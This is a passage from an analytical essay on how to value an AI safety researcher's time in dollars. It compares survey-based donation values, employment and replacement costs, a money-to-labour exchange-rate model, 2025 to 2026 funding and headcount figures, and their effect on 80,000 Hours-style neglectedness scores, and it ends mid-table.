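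Leaders gave higher valuations in 2018, when the means were over $1 million for a junior hire and over $7 million for a senior one. Rethink Priorities points out that those figures were for losing an existing employee for three years, with nobody else able to employ them and no adjustment for a replacement. Comparing the two sets of answers therefore can't show whether leaders' opinions changed.

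### Two estimates from outside the surveys

In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), 80,000 Hours guessed that the work of an active member of effective altruism was worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year. Assuming an average of 20 more years of work, after allowing for people who drop out, that is $1 million to $10 million per member. The central estimate for all 7,400 members was about $20 billion, or $2.7 million per person, which is $135,000 a year without discounting.

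This estimate is close to the survey results but doesn't independently confirm them. 80,000 Hours had published the surveys itself, and it described its 2021 figures as mostly off the top of the author's head. Exceptional people account for much of the total, so the typical member's work would be worth less than $135,000 a year.

A more careful estimate for AI safety came two years later, in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023). A reader, porby, asked how much extra funding in 2028 would be better for the field than one more full-time safety researcher starting immediately. Lauro Langosco, a manager of the fund, which makes many small grants for AI safety, made a "wild guess" of $500,000 to $10 million, as a 90% interval.

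Another manager, Daniel Eth, gave a calculation, speaking personally and not for the fund. Eth started with an alignment researcher who is only just worth funding and costs about $100,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, paying $100,000 a year forever is equivalent to $1 million today:

$100,000 ÷ 0.10 = $1 million

If that money grows at 10% a year until 2028, it becomes

$1 million × 1.1⁵ = $1.6 million

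Eth rounded this to $1–2 million. He had in mind a researcher somewhat more promising than a recent graduate of a leading university who wants six to twelve months' funding for an independent project. Much of the value of funding such people comes from the chance that one of them will be surprisingly good at research.

The limited length of a career has a fairly small effect on the estimate at a 10% discount rate. Thirty years of funding would be equivalent to about $1.5 million in 2028. Elsewhere in the discussion, Eth gave a median estimate of about 15 years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If AI replaced the researcher after 15 years, the figure would fall to about $1.2 million, still within Eth's range.

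The estimate depends much more on the $100,000, which is a cost. Eth assumes funders keep supporting researchers until the next one is only just worth the money, so the value of that last researcher's work equals the cost of funding it. The $1 million to $2 million is therefore an employment cost in a different form, and we can't use it to judge whether researchers are worth more than they cost. If the cost were $400,000 a year, the same calculation would give $6.4 million after five years, even if the research were no better.

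Eth also noted that the net value is close to zero if funders have to pay this researcher, because they could have spent the same money equally well on something else. Someone who offered the researcher's work for free would add the whole $1 million to $2 million.

Better researchers are worth more than this. Eth thought a decent number of people would probably be worth ten times as much, and that 100 times as much would be rare but not unimaginable. In 2028 money, those multiples come to $10 million to $20 million and $100 million to $200 million. Funding these researchers costs a small fraction of that value, but the calculation doesn't show how to identify them.

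## Why the answers differ by a factor of ten or more

In 2018 the median leader wanted $3 million to give up a senior employee for three years, at least thirty times the typical salary, which 80,000 Hours then put at under $100,000 a year. Part of the gap comes from comparing three years with one. Most of the rest comes from leaders answering different questions, so a very high figure doesn't necessarily mean anyone has misjudged the employee.

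### The four prices in one unit

Converting the 2018 medians to annual figures gives $150,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. This reduces the gap between the senior figure and a $100,000 salary from thirtyfold to tenfold.

The $2.5 million for adding a technical safety researcher covers a whole career. To spread a lump sum over n years at a discount rate r:

value per year = lump sum × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

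Over 20 years, this gives about $420,000 a year at the 16% rate that leaders applied to donations, and about $1 million at the 41% rate they applied to people. The earlier conversion gave $349,000 and $727,000 at the same rates. It assumed a 30-year career, but its figures are lower mainly because it left the first year undiscounted, while this one treats each year's work as arriving at the end of the year. At the 41% rate, counting work at the end of the year raises the answer by 41%, and making the career ten years longer or shorter barely changes it.

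The prices are comparable only if they all include pay or all exclude it. 80,000 Hours defines the value a hire adds as the extra impact minus salary, management time and other hiring costs. Leaders who used this definition had already subtracted pay, but nobody knows how many did. The table assumes they all did and adds back the cost of employment, which is $400,000 a year for the recent figures and $150,000 for the 2018 figures. The $150,000 is a guess based on a salary of just under $100,000 plus overheads.

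| Price of one year's work | Beyond the cost of employment | With the cost of employment |
|---|---|---|
| Employment cost, on a $200,000 salary | $0 | $400,000 |
| Replacement cost, if a quarter of fellows would not have joined anyway | $41,000 | $441,000 |
| Opportunity cost, as donations forgone | $88,000 | $488,000 |
| Opportunity cost, as income forgone | $600,000 | $1 million |
| Donation value, junior hire | $150,000 | $300,000 |
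| Donation value, safety researcher, at 16% | $420,000 | $570,000 |
| Donation value, safety researcher, at 41% | $1.03 million | $1.18 million |
| Donation value, senior hire | $1 million | $1.15 million |

The highest price in the left-hand column is 25 times the cost of training a replacement, while the highest in the right-hand column is about four times the lowest. Comparing a training cost that excludes salary with a donation value therefore gives a very large gap, most of which disappears once both figures include salary. Adjusting the 2018 figures for inflation would raise them by about 30%, which wouldn't change the comparison much.

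The table compares typical figures, but individual leaders disagreed far more. The middle 80% of answers for a senior hire ran from about $127,000 to $6.7 million a year, a more than fiftyfold range that would remain whatever units were used.

### Large answers and proven employees

Using means would give higher prices than those in the table. The 2018 mean for a senior hire was about $2.5 million a year, two and a half times the median. According to 80,000 Hours, nine of the 27 respondents said $10 million or more, so those nine account for at least $90 million of the roughly $200 million total. For junior hires, seven of 26 said at least $1 million.

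The mean is the right figure for valuing everybody together if a senior person really is worth that much at those nine leaders' organisations, but if the leaders guessed badly, their errors distort the estimate for the whole field. 80,000 Hours found that weighting the 2017 answers by each organisation's budget made little difference, so the highest answers probably didn't come mainly from the biggest employers. With so few answers, the median is safer for a typical hire, but it may well understate the total.

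The survey also asked about people already in the job. An employer has finished searching for them, trained them and learned to trust them, and none of this is true of the next applicant. An invented case shows how much that can matter. A proven junior employee is worth $450,000 over three years, after pay. To find another, the employer spends a month of senior staff time, which 80,000 Hours values at $100,000 for illustration. Half of new hires work out, and each failure costs a further $50,000 before the person leaves. The expected value of starting the search is

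0.5 × $450,000 − 0.5 × $50,000 − $100,000 = $100,000

or about $33,000 a year, compared with $150,000 a year for the employee who is already there. This employer would be right to turn down $400,000 to lose the employee, and also right to think hard before advertising a second job.

### The runner-up and the manager's time

An employer that loses its first choice can often hire somebody else. For junior posts, the estimated loss from doing so in Moss and Sleegers's 2024 survey was about a third of the loss from leaving the post empty.

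Management time widens the difference between two candidates. In the earlier example from 80,000 Hours, subtracting $100,000 of management time from outputs of $150,000 and $110,000 turned a 36% difference into a fivefold one. If the better candidate also needed only half as much supervision, the values would be $100,000 and $10,000, a tenfold difference. But if managing either of them cost $20,000, the better one would add only 44% more.

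The fivefold gap is worth only $40,000 a year, so it can't explain a price of $1 million. A price that high requires an organisation with a great deal of impact per employee. 80,000 Hours gives the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator with about 25 staff that was directing around $100 million a year to other charities. If a new employee improved the impact of those donations by 2%, the gain would be $2 million a year. Subtracting $1 million for management and $100,000 for salary leaves $900,000 a year, or $2.7 million over three years. That is close to the median for a senior hire, although 80,000 Hours meant the numbers only to show that such a value is possible. The argument applies more easily to someone who directs large grants than to someone who runs experiments.

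A leader who leaves out management time will give too high an answer. If the junior employee valued at $450,000 over three years also takes up $100,000 of a manager's time each year that the leader hasn't counted, the true figure is $150,000, or $50,000 a year.

### Money that is easy to raise

A high price for a hire can also mean that the organisation has little use for more money. 80,000 Hours reported that leaders in 2018 rated how much shortages of talent and funding held their organisations back, on a scale from 0 to 4. Talent averaged 2.8 and funding 1.5. Some leaders rated both low, so their organisations may already have been about the right size or short of something else, such as ideas or managers.

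If an organisation can raise money whenever it wants to expand, an extra dollar there might do only a tenth as much good as it would at the best project still looking for funds. A hire whose work does as much good as $100,000 given to that project would then be worth $1 million in donations to the organisation. In principle, the organisation's leader should consider giving surplus money to that project, which would bring the answer back to $100,000. 80,000 Hours doubted that every leader had thought of this, because the question was about compensation paid to their own organisations. It concluded that answers from such organisations would be very poor evidence of how much donors should value direct work.

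A hypothetical hire illustrates most of these causes. The employee's work is worth $300,000 a year, measured in donations to the best unfunded project. The employee earns $100,000 and takes up $80,000 of a manager's time. The runner-up would have done work worth $240,000 at the same cost. The employer has plenty of money, so an extra dollar there does half as much good as at the best unfunded project.

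| What the leader works out | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Donations to the employer that would do as much good as the work | $600,000 |
| Donations to the best unfunded project that would do as much good | $300,000 |
| The same, after subtracting pay | $200,000 |
| The same, after subtracting pay and the manager's time | $120,000 |
| Gain from hiring this person and not the runner-up | $60,000 |

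The largest answer is ten times the smallest, and all five are correct.

### The dispute over slow hiring

When the 2018 figures came out, critics pointed out that they were hard to reconcile with the organisations' hiring. They asked why, if a junior employee was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, the organisations had hired only about 30 to 50 people in the past year and rejected applicants who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours later estimated that 20 to 40 jobs opened in a typical year and that under 10% of applications succeeded, sometimes far fewer.

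People who had worked on the survey replied that the figures described past hires, while recruiting decisions are about future ones. The organisations had fewer than 30 staff each and could train only a few newcomers at a time. One disgruntled employee could undo the work of several good ones. An organisation with room for three new people this year gains a lot if each of the three is a little better, and almost nothing from a fourth good applicant. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* makes the related point that placing a high value on recent employees doesn't make hiring the top priority.

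To show how both could be true, the survey's defenders described an organisation that spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million of value. A new hire who adds $1 million improves its results by 10%. That is a good return, but senior managers might get an even better one by spending their time on something else.

One critic, who had recruited for an organisation outside effective altruism, thought this example supported the opposite conclusion. Hiring takes up managers' time and donating doesn't, which is a reason to donate. Suppose all the candidates for the job decided to earn to give. The organisation would lose $1 million of work, but its managers would be free to do other work. If that other work was worth $950,000, the world would lose only $50,000 and would gain whatever the new donor gave. Someone able to donate $100,000 a year should then stay in industry, even though the organisation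 could truthfully say that its last hire was worth $1 million. The critic added that if organisations already divided their managers' time sensibly, one more hire would be worth roughly nothing on balance.

The defenders replied that once you subtract the value of the best alternative use of every resource, every option except the best comes out at zero or below, so a result near zero is good. The critic answered that the calculation had so far subtracted only the value of the managers' time, and still had to subtract the applicant's lost donations.

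They also thought leaders had probably allowed for day-to-day management, which would leave only the one-off effort of recruiting. If recruiting takes a month of a senior person's time, and that month is worth five of a junior's, it reduces the value of a junior hire over three years by 5/36, or about 14%. Finally, hiring takes the same staff time when a donation pays for the new employee. The critic agreed about that case, but pointed out that donations can also raise salaries, buy advertising or go to other charities.

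The critic seems right about applicants, who should use a figure that includes the cost of hiring them. A 14% correction is probably too small because it leaves out the chance that the hire fails. In the invented search above, recruiting costs and failures together removed more than three-quarters of the value. The defenders are right about people who already have the job and do it well, since quitting wouldn't recover what the employer spent on finding them.

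The case for donating also depends on what an extra dollar would do. The critic's argument is strongest when good projects are short of money, and much weaker when funders have more than they can find uses for.

### The exchange rate as a ratio

Economic theory gives a way to see how the price of a researcher should change as money becomes more plentiful. 80,000 Hours describes the future impact of effective altruism as depending on committed funds, committed people and the quality of ideas, and compares these to capital, labour and productivity in models of economic growth. The simplest such model, applied to a research field, is

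output = M^a × L^b

where M is the money available for things other than researchers' pay, and L is labour in researcher-years (called N earlier). The exponent a is the percentage by which output rises when money rises by 1%, and b is the same for people. A third factor for the quality of ideas would multiply everything and cancel out below.

The marginal product of money is the output that one more dollar adds. In this model it is a × output ÷ M. The marginal product of labour, which is what one more researcher-year adds, is b × output ÷ L. The exchange rate v is the marginal product of labour divided by that of money:

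v = (b × output ÷ L) ÷ (a × output ÷ M) = (b/a) × (M/L)

For example, if a field has $500 million, 1,000 researchers, and equal exponents, v is $500,000. One more researcher is a 0.1% increase in people and $500,000 is a 0.1% increase in money, so the two add the same amount. If money doubles to $1 billion while the number of researchers grows by only 20%, v rises to about $833,000. This happens even if researchers are no more talented, because an extra dollar does less when there are fewer researchers per dollar.

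Salaries don't appear in the formula. A researcher's pay and v could be equal, but only if something pushes them together.

The formula treats all researchers as interchangeable, but hiring managers don't. Splitting L into juniors and seniors would give each group its own exchange rate, and the rate for seniors would be higher wherever they are scarce relative to the need for them. The formula also assumes that M is money in use and that a and b stay fixed. Nobody has measured these exponents for AI safety, and if b were twice a, every value of v above would double.

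The model also fixes how easily money can stand in for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 in this model. In a more general version,

v = k × (M/L)^(1/σ)

where k is a constant. When money can replace people easily, for instance by paying for AI agents that do much of a researcher's work, σ is high and v rises slowly. When every experiment needs its own supervisor, σ is low and v rises quickly. In the example, money per researcher rose by two-thirds. With σ = 2, v would reach only $645,000, and with σ = 0.5 it would reach about $1.4 million.

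The ratio of money to people can also fall. In 2015, 80,000 Hours argued that funding for effective altruism was growing faster than the number of people, which left a "funding overhang" and shortages of particular skills. A few years later it wondered whether the trend was reversing, since no new donor as large as Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving, had appeared. By 2021, rising asset prices had made donors much richer. An exchange rate from 2018 may therefore be out of date, even if the leaders judged it correctly at the time.

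### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for public grant proposals, estimates what the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
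| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No estimate | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

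The total slightly more than triples. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and several of the 2026 figures are uncertain. By November the OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its safety grants, and Longview had taken down the page with its $200 million target. If the OpenAI Foundation gave only the $130 million it described in June, and Longview only doubled its 2025 giving, the total would be about $1.65 billion, still nearly three times the 2025 total. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, about as much as in all of 2025.

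The number of people has almost certainly grown more slowly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 FTEs in September 2025 and found that the technical part of the field had been growing by 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate, it would have about 1,330 FTEs in 2026, and money per person would rise from about $515,000 to $1.39 million. With fixed exponents and σ = 1, v would rise by the same factor of 2.7.

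The growth is more informative than the levels. Manifund's total includes grants that pay salaries, which M should leave out. It also excludes company and government budgets, even though the headcount includes staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. The headcount probably misses many academics. These errors would mostly cancel out of the growth rate if they were about the same size in both years.

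A faster rise in the number of people would matter more. If about half of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows due to finish research programmes in 2026 found jobs in the field, headcount would roughly double, and money per person would rise by only 63%.

Multi-year grants exaggerate the growth a little. If Coefficient Giving's grantees spend each commitment evenly over two years, their spending rises 2.6-fold between 2025 and 2026, while commitments rise 2.8-fold. If the model is roughly right, it seems reasonable to conclude from all this that v has grown 1.6- to 2.7-fold in a year.

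Philanthropic funding for AI safety may grow substantially. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, almost $40 billion a year would go to all causes combined. If 5% of that annual giving went to AI safety, it would about equal the field's total philanthropic funding for 2026. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that his organisation had "basically no idea" how much money it would end up handling.

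Some of this money will sit unspent for a while because grantmakers have limited time to decide where it goes. The funders in Manifund's table have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, so each staff member has to place about $13 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on scaling its impact. It has shortened its investigations, and approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. If grantmakers can't keep up, an extra dollar does very little for now, and a person who can put the money to use is worth even more than the formula implies.

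### Why pay does not rise to match

A researcher-year could be worth $1.4 million and still cost only $400,000 to $600,000, because the nonprofit that hires the researcher doesn't earn the $1.4 million. The benefit goes to the world, and the nonprofit can bid only with money that a funder has agreed to give it. This limits how far employers can close the gap by bidding against each other. Pay has still risen, as METR's salary ranges show, and Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries.

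An organisation that raises its offer to one person may also have to raise everyone else's pay. If ten researchers earn $300,000 each and an eleventh will come only for $400,000, raising the others' pay to match costs another $1 million a year, so the eleventh hire costs $1.4 million a year in total. An employer who thought a researcher-year was worth $1.4 million would be indifferent about making the hire, but an outsider looking at the payroll would see salaries of less than a third of that value.

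An employer can avoid this by paying exceptional people more without raising everyone's pay, as METR says it may do, but unequal pay can cause resentment in a small team. The extra $1 million isn't all wasted, since it may persuade some of the ten to stay, and some of them may donate part of it.

Governments have less freedom to raise salaries. Berger told Smith that government safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff, which isn't surprising given that AISI pays far less than Anthropic.

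Higher pay also attracts people who mainly want the money, and employers find it hard to tell them apart from those who care about the problem. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests, on anecdotal evidence, that organisations looking for senior operations staff mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who care little about the mission. If the same is true of researchers, doubling salaries would bring many more applications but a smaller increase in the number of people managers want to hire.

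Higher pay also cannot quickly produce more experienced safety researchers, since training them takes years. Many of the best candidates outside the nonprofits already do safety research at a company, so a nonprofit that hires one of them by paying more does not add a researcher to the field.

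## Which valuation belongs in a neglectedness estimate

80,000 Hours' framework for comparing problems implicitly puts a dollar value on a researcher's time. It converts a problem's yearly resources into a score, and gives ten full-time staff the same score as $1 million. That values each person at $100,000 a year, a quarter of the $400,000 implied by MIRI's accounts for a researcher on a $200,000 salary.

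### The price in the scoring table

| Score | Direct spending per year | Full-time staff | Active supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer | 1,000 or fewer |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 | 10,000 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million | 1 billion |

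80,000 Hours calls this a "crowdedness score", although a higher score means a less crowded problem. The scale is logarithmic, and two points stand for a factor of ten. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so a user can add the scores for scale, solvability and neglectedness instead of multiplying the three factors. For money, the table follows the formula

score = 22 − 2 × log₁₀(dollars per year)

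Staff follow the same formula at $100,000 each, and supporters at $100 each.

When a problem receives several kinds of resource, 80,000 Hours uses the column with the lowest score and ignores the others. Its example is a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff. The staff alone would score 6, but the money is a much larger resource, so the money decides. (80,000 Hours gives the answer as 4, but $10 billion scores 2 in its own table.)

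Counting only the larger of the two resources, money or staff time, loses little accuracy. At worst the two are equal, and counting both would double the total and lower the neglectedness score by 0.6. That is small compared with the difference of 4 or more in total scores that 80,000 Hours requires to be reasonably confident in a ranking. If the money pays the staff, counting only the larger resource also avoids counting their salaries twice.

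However, the price put on a researcher can determine which column is larger. Philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025 was about $566 million, which scores 4.5. The field's roughly 1,100 full-time staff score 5.9 at $100,000 each, so funding is the larger column and sets the estimate. At $1 million each, the staff score 3.9 and set it instead. The two columns are equal at about $515,000 per person, and the earlier comparison includes prices above and below that.

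More recent figures show how far apart the columns can be. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people researching AI alignment and control at about 1,000, and yearly investment in the problem at $1 billion. The headcount scores 6 and the money scores 4, so the problem looks ten times as neglected by headcount as by spending. The $1 billion is an upper estimate and pays for more than researchers' time, so these figures don't imply that a researcher costs $1 million.

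### Counting each salary once

The sum M + v × N works only if M excludes researchers' pay, which published funding totals usually include. An estimator who starts from a total of donations and values people at their employment cost should therefore add only the people whom somebody else pays:

total = donations + employment cost × staff whom donations don't pay

An estimator should add the cost of staff whose pay is not already in the funding total. These include safety researchers at AI companies, civil servants at government institutes, academics on university salaries, and employees of investor-funded start-ups. The estimator should also add volunteers, valued at a substitute's wage because they have no employment cost, but not employees of donation-funded nonprofits, independent researchers with philanthropic grants, or fellows on stipends. If a grant covers half of a professor's salary,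 the estimator should add only the other half. If the funding total already includes government budgets, the estimator should leave out the civil servants too.

Of the 1,100 FTEs in McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, about 110 work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, about 135 at government bodies, about 180 at universities, and the remaining 680 or so mostly at nonprofits. Suppose donations pay for all of the 680 and none of the other 425. At $400,000 per person, the 425 add $170 million to the $566 million of donations, for a total of $736 million. Adding all 1,100 people would count the 680 twice and give just over $1 billion, which is 37% too high.

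This split is rough, because philanthropists fund some of the university groups and investors fund some of the start-ups. A flat $400,000 is also too low for company staff. Valuing the 110 company researchers at $1.28 million each, the average for all Anthropic staff, would raise the total to about $833 million. The total should also include companies' spending on computing for safety research, but outsiders would find that hard to estimate.

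A price above employment cost needs a longer formula. Donations already include the employment cost of the people they pay for, so an estimator should add only the difference for them:

total = donations + (price − employment cost) × staff whom donations pay + price × everyone else

At $1 million per researcher, the total is about $1.4 billion ($566 million + $408 million + $425 million). Adding $1 million for everyone would give about $1.67 billion.

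### How many people there are

McAleese's revised count has 604 FTEs doing technical work at 67 organisations and 500 doing non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, at 49. McAleese found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn and published work. McAleese called the final figure for each organisation "an intuitive guess".

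Readers corrected some of the guesses upward and others downward. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated its technical staff at 18 FTEs, where McAleese had listed 10. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on the risks of highly advanced AI. The more serious complaint was that the list covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses many academics and several Chinese institutes that do similar work.

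McAleese agreed that the count leaves out people who do safety work outside the organisations it covers, so it is probably too low. One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. The 2022 analysis put fewer than 50 technical researchers in the field in 2016, while the 2025 version put more than 100 there. If McAleese keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years, today's figure could be 50% to 100% too low. This is weak evidence, though, because the method also changed. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while the 2025 model assumes that it always had its current staff, which alone would raise the figures for earlier years.

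In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, 80,000 Hours also suspects an undercount and estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks, though not all of them focus on AI systems that might seek power. Its ranking of problems lists 1,000 people for alignment and control, citing McAleese's figure of 1,100. Nearly half of those 1,100 do non-technical work, so the number doing technical research would be closer to 600.

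The closest thing to a count from 2026 covers only four companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's Bloomberg column, about 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined staff of more than 11,000. McAleese listed only 105 FTEs at the first three companies and didn't include xAI.

The teams may have grown in the six months between the two counts, but definitions could explain more of the gap. Mentat notes that Olson's count leaves "safety" undefined, so it may include people who deal with abusive users. McAleese estimated the size of company teams partly from their published research, which would miss people who publish little. If all 373 met McAleese's definition, the field would have about 1,370 FTEs. None of these headcounts include research done by AI systems.

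### What changing the price does

To see how much the price matters, take McAleese's 1,100 people and suppose the field also has $100 million a year of non-salary money. If p is the price of a researcher-year, total resources are

R = $100 million + p × 1,100

If returns are logarithmic, the good that an extra unit does is proportional to the percentage it adds to R. The last column gives the score that 80,000 Hours' table assigns to R.

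| Price of a researcher-year | R | Increase from an extra $1 million | Increase from an extra researcher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $210 million | 0.476% | 0.048% | 5.4 |
| $200,000 | $320 million | 0.313% | 0.063% | 5.0 |
| $400,000 | $540 million | 0.185% | 0.074% | 4.5 |
| $600,000 | $760 million | 0.132% | 0.079% | 4.2 |
| $1 million | $1.2 billion | 0.083% | 0.083% | 3.8 |

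Between the first row and the last, the price of a researcher's time rises tenfold, an extra dollar becomes 5.7 times less useful, and an extra researcher becomes only 1.75 times more useful. The higher price makes each new researcher count for more, but it also raises the value of the 1,100 researchers already there. Once people make up most of the total, the two effects nearly cancel. However high the price is, one more researcher can't increase the total by more than 1/1,100, or 0.091%.

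The two changes always multiply to the change in price, here 5.7 × 1.75 = 10. Their relative sizes depend on how much money the field has. With $1 billion of non-salary money instead of $100 million, the same rise in price makes an extra dollar only 1.9 times less useful and an extra researcher 5.3 times more useful. The price therefore matters most to donors when a field is short of money, and to job-seekers when it has plenty. AI safety has been moving towards the second case, since its funding has grown faster than its staff.

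In the $100 million example, the tenfold rise in price lowers the neglectedness score by 1.5 points, which is too little to overturn a lead of 4 points but could turn a clear lead into what 80,000 Hours considers a close call. For a job-seeker, the change is only about half a point. 80,000 Hours adds as many as 4 points for how well a problem suits someone, so a job-seeker would usually learn more from testing whether they are good at the work than from refining the price.

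An error in the headcount, by contrast, can change how AI safety compares with other problems for both donors and job-seekers. If the field really has 3,000 people, valued at $400,000 each, then R is $1.3 billion instead of $540 million, and both an extra dollar and an extra researcher become 2.4 times less useful.

These results depend on logarithmic returns. More generally, the value of an extra dollar could be proportional to 1/R^η, where η = 1 gives logarithmic returns and a higher η means that returns diminish faster.

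| η | Value of an extra dollar when the price rises tenfold | Value of an extra researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls 2.4-fold | Rises 4.2-fold |
| 1 | Falls 5.7-fold | Rises 1.75-fold |
| 2 | Falls 33-fold | Falls 3.3-fold |

In the bottom row, a higher price makes the field look so crowded that even the next researcher looks less useful. Some problems may not fit any row. If most of the benefit comes only when a solution is complete, earlier work brings the solution closer, and an extra dollar could do more good in a crowded field than in an empty one. Nobody knows which of these cases best describes AI safety.

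We also can't use the calculation to find the correct price. It values an extra researcher at p/R and an extra dollar at 1/R, so dividing the first by the second just gives back p, the price we assumed. Suppose someone could either join the field or donate $300,000 a year to it. Donating looks better if we price a researcher-year at $200,000, and joining looks better if we price it at $400,000. To learn which price is right, we would need other evidence, such as what recent grants and hires have achieved.

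### Does using one unit throughout make the price cancel out?

80,000 Hours notes that people can weight some kinds of effort more heavily than others and still get roughly the same answer, as long as they use the same weights for neglectedness and solvability. If this also applied to prices, the choice of price would matter much less. Whether it applies depends on what "doubling the resources" means.

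Suppose doubling means adding only money. At $100,000 per researcher, R is $210 million, and an estimator thinks another $210 million would solve 2% of the problem, or 0.0095% per $1 million. At $1 million per researcher, doubling means adding $1.2 billion, which would solve more than 2%. If every dollar were as useful as the last, it would solve 11.4%, which is still 0.0095% per $1 million. If diminishing returns cut the 11.4% to 6%, the answer would be 0.005% per $1 million, and the two valuations would give answers that differ by a factor of 1.9 instead of 5.7.

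But the estimator has to revise the 2%, and I doubt many would.

Solvability is usually the hardest factor to estimate, and 80,000 Hours' table for it goes up by factors of ten, from 0.01% of the problem to 100%. Someone who has chosen "about 1%" will probably keep it when the dollar value of a researcher's time changes, and the full 5.7-fold difference then carries through to the result.

Now suppose doubling means twice the money and twice the people. Another $100 million and another 1,100 researchers would solve the same fraction of the problem whatever dollar value we put on a researcher's time, so that fraction doesn't need revising. But the higher valuation still raises R from $210 million to $1.2 billion, and the value of an extra dollar still falls 5.7-fold. Using one unit throughout doesn't help here, because the estimator still has to decide how much of the progress to credit to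 the money and how much to the people.

Consistency matters more for deciding which work to include. The few thousand people in 80,000 Hours' larger estimate work on several AI risks, so dividing the harm from only one of those risks by all their effort would make that risk look less neglected than it is.

### Matching the price to the question

Employment cost suits comparisons between problems because published budgets already use it. 80,000 Hours puts yearly spending on preventing catastrophic pandemics at about $10 billion, again as an upper estimate. With AI safety at $736 million, pandemic prevention looks about 14 times as crowded. If we valued only the AI safety researchers at $1 million each, AI safety's total would rise to $1.4 billion and the ratio would fall to about 7, even though the amount of work in each field had not changed. We could also consistently use donation values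 for both fields, but we would have to ask leaders in pandemic prevention how much in donations they would give up for a hire.

A funder who wants to expand the field should use replacement cost. Suppose the funder wants 200 more junior researchers, and a quarter of the people it trains would not have joined otherwise. At the earlier estimate of $204,000 per additional researcher, training costs about $41 million, on top of $80 million a year to employ them. A budget based on employment cost alone would leave out the $41 million.

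A replacement cost of $204,000 per researcher seems to suit solvability, which measures what doubling the field would achieve. Training another 1,100 researchers at that price would cost about $224 million, though the true cost would be higher because mentors are scarce. Replacement cost is a poor way to value the researchers already in the field, because somebody has already paid to train them, and including that cost would count past spending as this year's effort.

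A government might use opportunity cost to judge whether society gains when someone moves into safety research. If a researcher's work would be worth $500,000 a year to society in another job and $800,000 in safety, society gains $300,000 a year from the move, leaving aside differences in overheads. The nonprofit's salary doesn't affect this gain, because it only determines who gets the money. The relevant measure is forgone output, and forgone income is at best a substitute for it. Neither measures how much safety work is already under way, since both depend on jobs outside the field.

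Donation value is the right measure for someone choosing between working in AI safety and donating. At the 2018 median of about $420,000 a year beyond pay, working looks much better than donating $88,000 a year from an industry salary, as in the earlier example. If the donor instead gave half of their after-tax income and received a three-for-one match, charities would get $880,000, and donating would look better, provided the money went to AI safety or something equally useful.

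The $420,000 figure applies only if nobody else would do the work. If a runner-up would take the job and the loss were about a third as large, as it was for junior posts in Moss and Sleegers's survey, this researcher would add about $140,000 a year. That is still more than $88,000, but less than the $176,000 that charities would receive with a one-for-one match. People making this choice would therefore benefit from asking the employer how good the next applicant is, which could matter more than anything in the surveys.

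### Reporting people and money separately

Donation value tries to measure the exchange rate between money and researchers, but it is a poor price to use for the field's total. In the earlier model with equal exponents, the exchange rate is money divided by researchers. Multiplying that rate by the number of researchers gives back the money, so the total is always twice the money, however many researchers there are. In the earlier example of $500 million and 1,000 researchers, the total is $1 billion. If half the researchers quit, the exchange rate doubles to $1 million per researcher and the total is still $1 billion.

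In the model with logarithmic returns, this total gives the correct value of an extra dollar. It is useless as a measure of how much work the field is doing, because it doesn't change when half the staff leave. If staff were instead valued at a fixed employment cost of $400,000 each, the total would fall from $900 million to $700 million.

With the same model, an estimator can do without a price for researchers' time. If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to a ÷ M and the value of an extra researcher to b ÷ L, where M is a field's money, L is its headcount, and a and b are the exponents for money and people. When two fields have similar exponents, the exponents cancel out, so donors can compare the fields by money and job-seekers can compare them by headcount.

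Suppose two problems are equally large and equally solvable. The first has $500 million in non-salary funding and 1,100 researchers, and the second has $100 million and 5,000 researchers.

| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Non-salary money | $500 million | $100 million |
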